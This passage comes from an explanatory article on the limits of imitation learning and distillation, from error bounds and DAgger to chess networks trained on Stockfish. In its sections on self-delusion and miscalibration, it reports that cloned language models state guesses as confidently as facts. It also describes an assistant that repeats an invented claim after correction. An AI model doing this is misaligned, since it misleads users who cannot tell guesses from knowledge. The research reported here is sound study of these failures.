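with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, D² is below about 0.004 with 99% probability. The length of the sequences does not appear in the formula, so a long demonstration is no harder to copy than a short one.

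When the expert's policy is not among the candidates, the imitator's error can grow with the length of the answer. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best candidate has a D² of at most ε², but behavioural cloning chooses one whose D² is roughly ε² times the number of steps, up to about 1. If ε² is 0.0001, the copy of a ten-step answer might be close to the expert's, while the copy of a ten-thousand-step answer might have little in common with it. More demonstrations would not solve this, because behavioural cloning would still choose the wrong candidate.

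A different training method could do better in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to find a candidate nearly as good as the best one, whatever the length. But the method they know of is impractical, and any method that adds up a separate score for each step has the same problem with length. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the problem entirely for one simple class of language models. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how much the problem affects real models.

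### The capacity gap

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the quality of a teacher model affects its student, using language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which they produced worse ones. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues score each model by its average surprise per token on ordinary web text, so lower is better. In their formula, the student's score is the teacher's score plus a penalty for imperfect copying. Suppose the teacher scores 2.4 and the penalty is 0.2, so the student scores 2.6. A stronger teacher might score 2.2 but be harder to copy, raising the penalty to 0.5. The student would then score 2.7, which is worse. In all their experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how much their predictions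 differ, rose as the teacher improved.

The gap depends on training as well as size. The teacher's size and amount of training affected the student only through the teacher's own score, while the student's ability to keep up depended on both its own size and its training. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that developers could calculate the best teacher size from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that a simple rule of this kind holds in the special case where each teacher has had the most efficient amount of training for its size.

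These losses are gradual, unlike the robot's. A language model normally gives every token at least a small probability, so nothing the teacher writes is strictly impossible for it. But copying a strong model's long chain of reasoning leaves less room for error than predicting web text, because the small model has to get many steps right in a row. Rohatgi and colleagues' theory allows the largest losses on long sequences. Choosing a weaker teacher can help, as a crude compromise between what the strong model can do and what the small one can copy.

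### The imitation gap

A bigger imitator might catch up with an expert that is only more capable, but size doesn't help if the expert has seen something the imitator can't see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for the resulting loss in performance. Researchers often create this gap themselves. For example, they may train a robot to find its way around a building by having it imitate a program that has the complete floor plan, while the robot has only a camera.

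In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, there are four doors. The first has a combination lock and is worth 1 point. The other three are unlocked. Opening one of them earns 2 points, opening either of the others loses 2, and the good door changes each round. Only the expert knows which door is good, and it always opens that one. Each unlocked door therefore comes up about a third of the time in the recordings, and the imitator learns to open one of the three at random. On average it scores (2 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −0.67. It could have scored 1 every round by working out the combination, which never changes, but the expert never touches the lock.

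Weihs and colleagues prove that this is what copying does in general, provided the imitator is flexible enough. If the imitator observes o and the full situation is s, it learns the policy

π(a | o) = average of the expert's π(a | s) over all situations s that look like o.

The average can be a bad policy even if every policy in it was perfect. For example, a corridor has positions numbered from −10 to 10, with the goal at one end. The imitator starts in the middle and can see only one step in each direction. The expert knows where the goal is and walks there in 10 steps. Without that knowledge, the best plan is to walk towards one end and turn round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But the expert goes left in half the cases and right in the other half, so the imitator learns to choose a direction at random at every step. On average, it takes 81 steps to see either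 end and 91 steps in all to reach the goal.

Turning round at the wrong end is exploration, which the expert doesn't need to do. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) traces the problem to this, and adds assumptions about the penalty for exploring. Weihs and colleagues instead train a second imitator to find out where what the imitator sees is enough to predict the expert's actions. The main imitator copies the expert in those situations and learns from rewards in the others. This worked better than pure imitation or pure reinforcement learning across a range of simulated tasks, but it requires a reward, and developers often choose imitation so that they don't need one.

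### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

The imitator in the corridor keeps both possibilities open, but an imitator that remembers its own steps may not. In every recording where the expert's first step is to the right, the goal is on the right. If the imitator happens to step right and interprets that step as it would the expert's, it will conclude that the goal is on the right. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion.

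The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so in the recordings it always opens the box with the prize. An imitator that doesn't know has to choose at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half.

Another of their examples shows how the mistake can survive contrary evidence. There are five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. For an observer watching the expert, the probability that machine k is the best would now be proportional to

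P(k) × P(play | k) × P(result | k, play).

The middle factor accounts for the evidence that the expert's choice gives about what the expert knows. The imitator should leave this factor out for its own choices, since they give no such evidence.

| | Own play treated as the expert's | Own play treated as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for machine 3 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Weight for each other machine | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
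| Chance that machine 3 is best | 0.03 / 0.09 = 33% | 0.05 / 0.65 = 8% |

In the left-hand column, losing on machine 3 has raised the chance that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%. The imitator is now more likely to play it again, and each further play will count as more evidence that machine 3 is the best.

The right-hand column treats the play as an intervention, like switching on the brake light by hand. When the system chooses a machine at random, only the result is evidence about which machine is best. In the notation of causal analysis, the corrected calculation gives P(k | do(play), result), where "do" marks an action the system took itself. Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of each version, with twenty plays in each. The imitator settled on the wrong machine in two of the three simulations with the mistaken calculation, but with the corrected one it was mostly playing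 the best machine by the end of all three.

To train a network to make this correction, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own actions and have the expert show what it would have done at each point. The network then learns from what the expert would have done and from the results of its own actions. The expert has to be available during training, because recordings alone are not enough in general. If the imitator plays machine 3 where the recording has machine 1, the recording can't show what happens next. Another recording that begins with machine 3 might come from a session with a different best machine. More recordings don't help, because the expert's hidden knowledge affected its choices in all of them. To learn from recordings alone, a developer has to make assumptions about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind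 actions".

The conclusion is too strong for many practical cases, as they acknowledge. If the imitator's observations soon reveal what the expert knew, the two calculations give nearly the same answer. This may be true for a language model with a long, detailed prompt, but it may not be for one with a vague prompt, which also reads its own earlier words as part of the text it is continuing. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that invents a menu item, accepts the customer's correction, and then repeats its original claim when the customer asks again.

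### When hidden information doesn't matter

Some information hidden from the imitator makes no difference to its success. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when this is so in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. They consider a system that learns to drive from drone videos of a highway. The videos show the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers saw and used.

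In the simplified version, a driver can either accelerate or not, and the right choice depends on the light. The human drivers always choose correctly and score 1. Speeds and positions don't predict the driver's choice, so an imitator that perfectly copies the visible pattern accelerates half the time. It accelerates as often as the human drivers but not always at the right moments, so it scores 0.5.

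Copying avoids this problem if the imitator sees everything that the expert's action depended on. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. The imitator must see some set of features such that, once their values are known, the expert's choice of action gives no further information about the outcome beyond the action's own effects. The imitator can then copy how the expert acted given those features. The tail light breaks this condition because it affects both what the driver does and whether that action is right. If the light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, copying would work.

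*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which an imitator can recover missing information. A human driver reacts to car horns, and the imitator has no microphone. If it has cameras facing in every direction, it can see the cars that cause the honking and match the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, no policy scores better than 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

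They also extend the condition to a series of actions. Checking each action separately against the expert's record isn't enough, because the imitator's first action will be followed by its own later actions rather than the expert's. The check has to start from the last action and work backwards, replacing the expert with the imitator at each step. A later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake harmless.

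Checking these conditions requires a diagram of what causes what, which the recordings don't provide. A developer who leaves the tail light out of the diagram will get the wrong answer. The conditions are also strict, since they are met only if copying works in every environment that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that the frequencies in the data can sometimes make successful imitation possible even when the conditions aren't met.

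### Stating guesses as facts

Leo Gao applied a similar argument to language models in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). A human expert rarely needs to ask a question or admit ignorance. An imitator that knows less should do so more often, but copying teaches it to do so at the expert's rate. It therefore guesses at what it doesn't know and continues as confidently as if it had looked the answer up. Suppose the expert knows the answers to 95% of questions and admits ignorance on the other 5%, while the imitator knows only 60%. If the imitator admits ignorance as rarely as the expert does, it has to guess on at least 35% of the questions.

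Gao thought the worst part was that nothing signals the failure, since the model's guesses look just like its informed answers. He also noted that the same failure occurs when the expert has more ability instead of more information. For example, an imitator that is worse than its expert at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator as rarely as the expert does.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the argument in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. One of his examples was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If a model has already learned the answer, "Solo", training on this question teaches it to give answers that it knows. If it hasn't, the same training teaches it to answer anyway. The people who write the training examples usually don't know which facts the model knows. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn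 to invent facts more often, because they know less than ChatGPT does.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of unknown facts directly. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained it on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. But as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Its accuracy on new questions closely followed the formula

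accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the number of known facts it had learned to answer in training, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. In the worst case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts. When they stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best. After 50 passes through the data, it answered only 55.8% of them. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

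*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) examines how models answer questions on subjects they know nothing about. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the models imitate the answers that accompanied unknown examples in training. This is close to what Schulman predicted. It also suggests a remedy. Pairing the unknown examples with an admission of ignorance should teach the model to admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions.

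But a newer experiment shows that copied behaviour does not explain all of the damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had names like Loc_fcfb46ee. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should reduce its accuracy on real places equally. With 10,000 invented places, the realistic names reduced that accuracy by 10.3 percentage points and the code-like names by 2.1. With a million, the realistic names reduced it by 39 points. The code-like names reduced it by no more than 4 points at any scale. Partly realistic names had an effect in between.

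Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts mostly interfere with old facts about similar things. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may put Milan there too. This interference probably also explains much of the decline that Gekhman and colleagues found. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean errors about facts the model once knew, and their results are good evidence about those errors. The results are weaker evidence against Schulman, who was mainly concerned with how a model handles questions it could never answer.

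Their remedy is itself a form of imitation. They save a copy of the model before it learns the new facts, and penalise the model during training if its probabilities move too far from those of the saved copy. In their main experiment, this reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The saved copy is a suitable expert because it has no information that the model lacked at the start.

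Schulman thought that developers should include examples of admitting uncertainty in the training data, but that copying them would not teach a model when to be uncertain. He recommended teaching that with reinforcement learning, which can reward correct answers, penalise wrong ones, and score admissions of ignorance in between. Developers of the leading models in 2026 use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which encourages guessing if the reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance. How often these models guess therefore depends on that training as well as on any expert they copied.

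## What happens in situations the expert never demonstrated?

An imitator can have all the expert's ability and information and still fail, because its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. Suppose a self-driving car trained on recordings of good drivers drifts slightly towards the kerb. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back, and the car is more likely to make a second mistake there than it was to make the first. Either causal confusion or ordinary imprecision can cause the first mistake.

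### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the total error from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task takes T steps and the imitator can lose at most 1 point at each step. In the situations that the expert visits, the imitator picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε per step. The chance that it departs from the expert somewhere in a run is then at most Tε. If it never departs, it does exactly as well as the expert. If it does, it can lose at most T points. The expected loss is therefore at most

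Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10 points out of 100. An imitator can lose this much. Suppose it errs on the first step in 10% of runs and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, so its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. If that first mistake puts it in a ditch for the rest of the run, it loses all 100 points in those runs, or 10 on average across all runs. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the run, it would lose about 4.9 points on average, because a late mistake leaves fewer steps to lose. For a task of 200 steps, the bound rises to 40.

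Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered an imitator whose error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the imitator acts first and the expert finishes. Handing over one step later changes who chooses one action, and this matters only if the imitator gets that action wrong. The change therefore costs at most u times the chance of an error at that step. It takes T such changes to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the imitator alone, so the total loss is at most

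uTε.

The table gives this bound for the same ε and T.

| After a wrong action | u | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The expert could carry on as if nothing had happened | 1 | 0.1 |
| The expert would need five steps to get back on course | 5 | 0.5 |
| Even the expert could not recover | 100 | 10 |

The bound falls from 10 points to 0.1 when mistakes are easy to recover from, but it does not improve when nobody can recover from them.

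The two bounds use different error rates. A cloned driver might err once in 1,000 steps in the middle of the lane and once in two steps at the kerb. Its ε is 0.001 in the first formula, but could be much higher in the second. To benefit from the second formula, a developer has to train the imitator in the situations it will reach, and these depend on how the training turns out.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It finds the situations by letting the imitator act:

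1. The expert performs the task, and the developer records each situation and action.
2. The developer trains an imitator on the record.
3. The imitator performs the task, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
4. The expert says what it would have done in each of these situations.
5. The developer adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator on everything.
6. The developer repeats steps 3 to 5, then keeps whichever imitator did best in testing.

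If the first imitator drifts to the kerb, the expert says to steer back towards the middle, and the next imitator can learn from that example. In the early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions in step 3, because the imitator is still so bad that on its own it would mostly reach situations a better one will never reach.

The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee also depends on how well the best single policy of the kind the developer is training can match the expert's answers across all the collected situations. An imitator too simple to match them well will still have a high error rate.

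Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of imitators, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

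DAgger helps less when the imitator has less influence on what it sees. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A wrong guess does little damage here because the program still sees the image of the next letter.

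DAgger requires an expert who can answer thousands of questions, though some later methods consult the expert only when the imitator is uncertain. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained imitator act, which is harmless in a racing game but not on a public road.

### Experts who never get into trouble

A more skilled expert can give less useful demonstrations. Ross and colleagues also tested imitation on Super Mario Bros., using as their expert a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what would happen next. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the cloned player had no example of what to do when pressed against one. It sometimes ended up in that position and often stayed there until time ran out. More demonstrations from the planner didn't help. A clumsier player who sometimes ran into obstacles, backed off and jumped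 would have shown it how to get out.

The stages were about 4,200 units long, and players trained with DAgger covered an average of 2,980. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the planner chose half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. One likely reason is that, without the planner's help, the early imitators filled the data with near-identical pictures of Mario stuck in one place. With some help, Mario got free and went on to meet other problems.

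Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, ran a small test of the same effect. The expert walks down a branching tree and always takes the leftmost branch, which earns the reward. The imitator takes a random action instead of its chosen one 20% of the time. It can always go back up a level, but the expert never demonstrated this because it never needed to. An imitator that only copied the demonstrations could not recover after a slip. An imitator that also practised in the tree, with a reward inferred from the demonstrations, learned to return to the expert's path.

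A perfect record contains no mistakes for the imitator to copy, but it also contains no recoveries. A developer who filters out every run that went wrong may therefore be discarding the only examples of how to correct a mistake.

### When length stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* showed in 2024 that the error of behavioural cloning often doesn't have to grow with T². Many researchers had thought this growth was unavoidable.

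The argument considers whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's run matches the expert's until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the imitator's run therefore equals the chance of one somewhere in the expert's run. The developer can estimate the chance for the expert's run from the recordings, without knowing what happens after a disagreement. Whatever happens, the imitator can lose at most R, the largest total reward available in a run.

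With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the result for behavioural cloning is

expert's score − imitator's score ≤ 8R × log(2N / δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most about 1.5% of R with 99% probability. If a run earns 1 point for success and 0 for failure, this is 0.015 points, whether the run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step can earn a point, then R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

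The older bound is still correct, but it only gives the loss that an error rate of 0.001 per step can cause, not how hard it is to achieve a lower rate. The older analysis was based on the assumption that a given number of demonstrations leads to about the same error rate per step, however long they are. But if the expert follows one policy throughout, each step of a long demonstration gives more evidence about that policy. Cloning with the logarithmic score uses this evidence, and so limits the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the run. If only one run in 1,000 contains a disagreement, the average loss over 100 steps is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points, as in the best case for DAgger.

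The result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the same policy apply at every step. When the expert chooses at random among several good actions, the guaranteed loss usually shrinks much more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues found that the loss can again grow with the length of the task when the imitator cannot represent the expert's policy. Their result also applies to the step-by-step scores that interactive methods such as DAgger use.

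Under these conditions, no method that questions the expert can improve on cloning in every case, though such methods can do much better in particular cases. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* constructs a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern and the second is simple. A cloned imitator has to learn the complicated pattern. An imitator that can question the expert can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it with the second, which takes far fewer examples.

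The experiments mostly agree with the theory. The researchers gave each imitator the same kind of network as its expert, so that it could represent the expert's policy. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitators got no worse relative to their experts as runs got longer. In a task of closing a series of open brackets in the right order, the imitators got worse as the series got longer. Longer series also required a more complicated expert, which probably explains the difference.

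### Steering wheels and joints

All these bounds assume that the imitator can often choose exactly the same action as the expert. This is possible for chess moves and words, but not for a steering angle. If the expert turns the wheel 4 degrees and the imitator turns it 4.01, that counts as a disagreement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average size of the error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but the chance of an exact match stays at zero. This means ε = 1, so the T² bound is uninformative.

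What matters for continuous actions is whether small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they may not, even in a system where disturbances normally die away. In their worst cases, the error when the imitator acts is at least a constant times

1.05^T × (error on the expert's situations),

until it reaches a fixed cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. At that rate, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would become 1.3 centimetres after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200.

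The proof involves two machines that respond differently to the controls. Each has its own expert, who keeps it steady but would destabilise the other machine. The recordings don't contain enough information to show which machine the imitator will be controlling, so an imitator that matches the expert will destabilise one of them. Sending no control signal would leave both machines stable, but wouldn't match the expert. In a simulation of such a case, sending no signal produced larger errors at first, but ended up better than every learned imitator.

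The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, as long as the imitator is what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple imitator has no memory, its actions vary smoothly with the situation, and any randomness in them is the same in every situation. More complicated imitators can avoid the problem in these examples. But if the machine is unstable on its own, like a broom balanced on a hand, in some cases no imitator can avoid the problem using the expert's ordinary recordings.

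Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that roboticists already used. One is to have the imitator plan several actions at a time and carry them out without checking the results in between. This helps if the machine is stable on its own. Errors grow because the imitator keeps reacting to the results of its earlier errors, and reacting less often gives the disturbances time to die away. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a separate low-level controller moves them to whatever position the imitator specifies.

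The other remedy works for less stable machines, provided the expert can keep them steady. The developer adds random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is enough to keep the imitator's errors from growing exponentially, without consulting the expert again. In their simulations of a running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

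The table summarises how the assumptions change the result.

| Setting | Main assumptions | Possible loss as T grows |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, general bound | The imitator usually matches the expert's action exactly | Up to T²ε |
| DAgger | The expert answers questions, and mistakes are recoverable | Up to uTε |
| Cloning whole runs | One fixed policy, which the imitator can represent | No growth if the total reward is limited; in proportion to T if every step counts |
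| Cloning continuous actions | A simple imitator that doesn't know how the machine responds | Exponential in the worst cases, up to a cap |

The exponential result shows only what can happen. The simulated walking robot in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also has continuous actions, and its imitators didn't get worse on longer runs. But a developer who has only recordings may not be able to tell whether they came from a machine whose imitators will get worse on longer runs.

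### When the expert gives bad advice

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so they avoid the problem with continuous actions. On-policy distillation deals with their other mistakes much as DAgger does, because the teacher scores text the student wrote.

DAgger works only if the expert gives good advice in situations it would never have reached itself. The planner in the Mario experiment could do this because it worked out a new plan from wherever Mario was. When the teacher is a language model, its probabilities describe what is likely to come next in the text, and don't come from a plan of this kind. If the student has written three pages of nonsense, the likely continuation may be more nonsense.

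*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2026, compared cases where the method worked with one where it failed. In one successful case, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. In the failed case, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions. Both students trained for 100 rounds and were tested on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students.

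| | Correct answers | Cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student gave more correct answers than before, but almost all of its answers ran to the 8,192-token limit and over a third were badly repetitive, problems its teacher's answers rarely had.

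The researchers traced the failure to the teacher's scores. They took answers that the students had written before training and ranked them by the teacher's score. The answers that the JustRL teacher scored highest were shorter and more often correct. Qwen3-4B gave its highest scores to long, repetitive answers, almost none of which were correct. A likely explanation is that once a phrase has appeared several times in a text, another repetition is the most probable continuation. If the teacher gives that repetition a higher probability than the student does, training makes the student more likely to produce it.

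The failure wasn't visible in the training curves. The loss fell as smoothly as in the successful case because the student was learning to match the teacher's scores. The researchers found a similar pattern with larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Both remedies keep the student away from texts where the teacher's scores are unreliable. The first is to ignore any answer that reaches the length limit. With the 4B teacher, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers still affected training. With the 8B teacher, the average rose by only half a percentage point. The second is to start with a student that has already had ordinary training on example answers. This student rarely wrote repetitive text from the start, and it reached 16.4%, partly because it began with higher accuracy.

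Even the successful students gained less than their scores suggest. The researchers had each model attempt every AIME problem 256 times. When a trained student solved a problem that the original model had not, the researchers gave the original another 768 attempts and checked the solutions by hand. They found no problem that only the trained student could solve. Training with the JustRL teacher raised the success rate on about 90% of the problems the original could already solve, in some cases from very low to high. In these experiments, the teacher mostly helped the student produce its good answers more often. The models were small and the tasks were all in mathematics, so larger students might gain more.

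### New tasks

A new task can also put an imitator in a situation the expert never demonstrated. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found that safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less well than the ability to do them, though developers often hope that a system that has learned to work safely on some tasks will do so on others.

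Each imitator was trained to copy either an expert that took safety into account or one that ignored it. In one experiment, the imitator flew a simulated four-rotor drone to different targets. One safe expert avoided forbidden zones, and another learned to cope with the worst disturbances that a limited force could cause. In a second experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, copied GPT-5.2 in software for managing customer records. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had instructions, for example, to warn the user about an invalid email address or to tell the user before saving personal information.

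| Task | Expert | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Follows safety instructions | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The errors measure how far the imitator's actions are from the expert's, on a different scale in each experiment. On training tasks, the safe and unsafe experts were about equally easy to copy. On new tasks, the imitator's errors were six to eight times as large with the safe quadcopter experts as with the unsafe one. The language model copied the unsafe expert almost as well on new tasks as on training tasks, but did clearly worse with the safe expert.

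Slutzky and colleagues argue that the best safe action changes more abruptly from task to task than the best action when safety is ignored. Suppose a forbidden zone lies between a quadcopter and its target. Moving the target a metre to the right barely changes the direct route, but it might move the best safe route to the other side of the zone. An imitator that has seen only nearby targets can therefore guess the direct route much more easily than the safe one.

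They prove a version of this for simple linear systems, where safety means withstanding disturbances. They compare how fast the best controller can change with the task when it has to be safe and when it doesn't. In the simplest case, with the other quantities set to 1, the ratio of these two rates is at least

1 / (6a),

where a is the share of the system's current state that carries over to the next step. If a is 0.01, the safe controller can change at least 17 times as fast. If a is 0.2, the formula guarantees a ratio of only 0.83, which doesn't show that safety is harder at all. But when the researchers estimated the ratio in randomly chosen systems, it was consistently above 1.

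The theory applies even when the imitator copies the expert perfectly on the training tasks, so more demonstrations of the same tasks would not remove the difficulty, though a wider range of tasks might. The results don't show how often the imitators caused harm, because a small difference from the expert's action can be serious while a large one is harmless. The language model experiment may exaggerate the problem, because GPT-5.2 was given the safety instructions, while the small model had to work out the rules from what GPT-5.2 did.

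### Copying in human cultures

People also copy what they don't understand, often with good results. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. The participants worked in chains of five, and each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a more dangerous case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava can release cyanide, and the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon remove it by scraping, grating, washing and boiling the root and leaving parts of it to stand for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, but the remaining cyanide can cause harm that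 takes years to appear, so a cook who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would notice nothing wrong. The wheel-builders could copy safely because they measured the speed after every attempt, whereas the cooks had no such test and relied on repeating the whole of a procedure that earlier generations had developed for the same plant. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the procedure, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

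## Does a copy that acts like the expert also reason like it?

An imitator can match its expert's actions by running the same computation or a different one that gives the same results. Chess engines are useful experts for studying the difference because researchers know how an engine chooses its moves and can look for signs of the same process in the copy.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on the judgements of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, and had them play without searching. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, started with 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion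 estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

The network receives a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, it predicts the estimate for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction. No part of the program works through the opponent's replies.

The table gives playing strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent scores about 76% of the available game points. Solving a puzzle means finding the whole winning sequence.

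| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised the answers to most of the puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the tournament ratings of the network and Stockfish suggest that Stockfish would still take about 91% of the points against it.

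Ruoss and colleagues also compared copying Stockfish's evaluations with copying its moves. They trained three small networks on a million games. The first learned the value of each move, as before. The second learned the value of each position and played the move that left its opponent in the worst position. The third used behavioural cloning, so it learned only which move Stockfish rated best.

| What the network copied | Puzzles solved | Same move as Stockfish |
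|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% |

The second and third networks had almost the same number of examples and agreed with Stockfish almost equally often. Yet the one that copied moves solved far fewer puzzles, so the rate of agreement reflected little of the difference between them. The first network had about 30 times as many examples, because most positions have many legal moves. When the researchers gave all three networks 40 million examples each, the two that copied evaluations were about equally strong, about 250 points ahead of the one that copied moves.

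This is probably because an evaluation carries more information than a record of the best move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying Stockfish's preferences over all legal moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The network that copied position values also had a small built-in advantage because it evaluated the position after each move instead of the one before it.

### What went wrong without search

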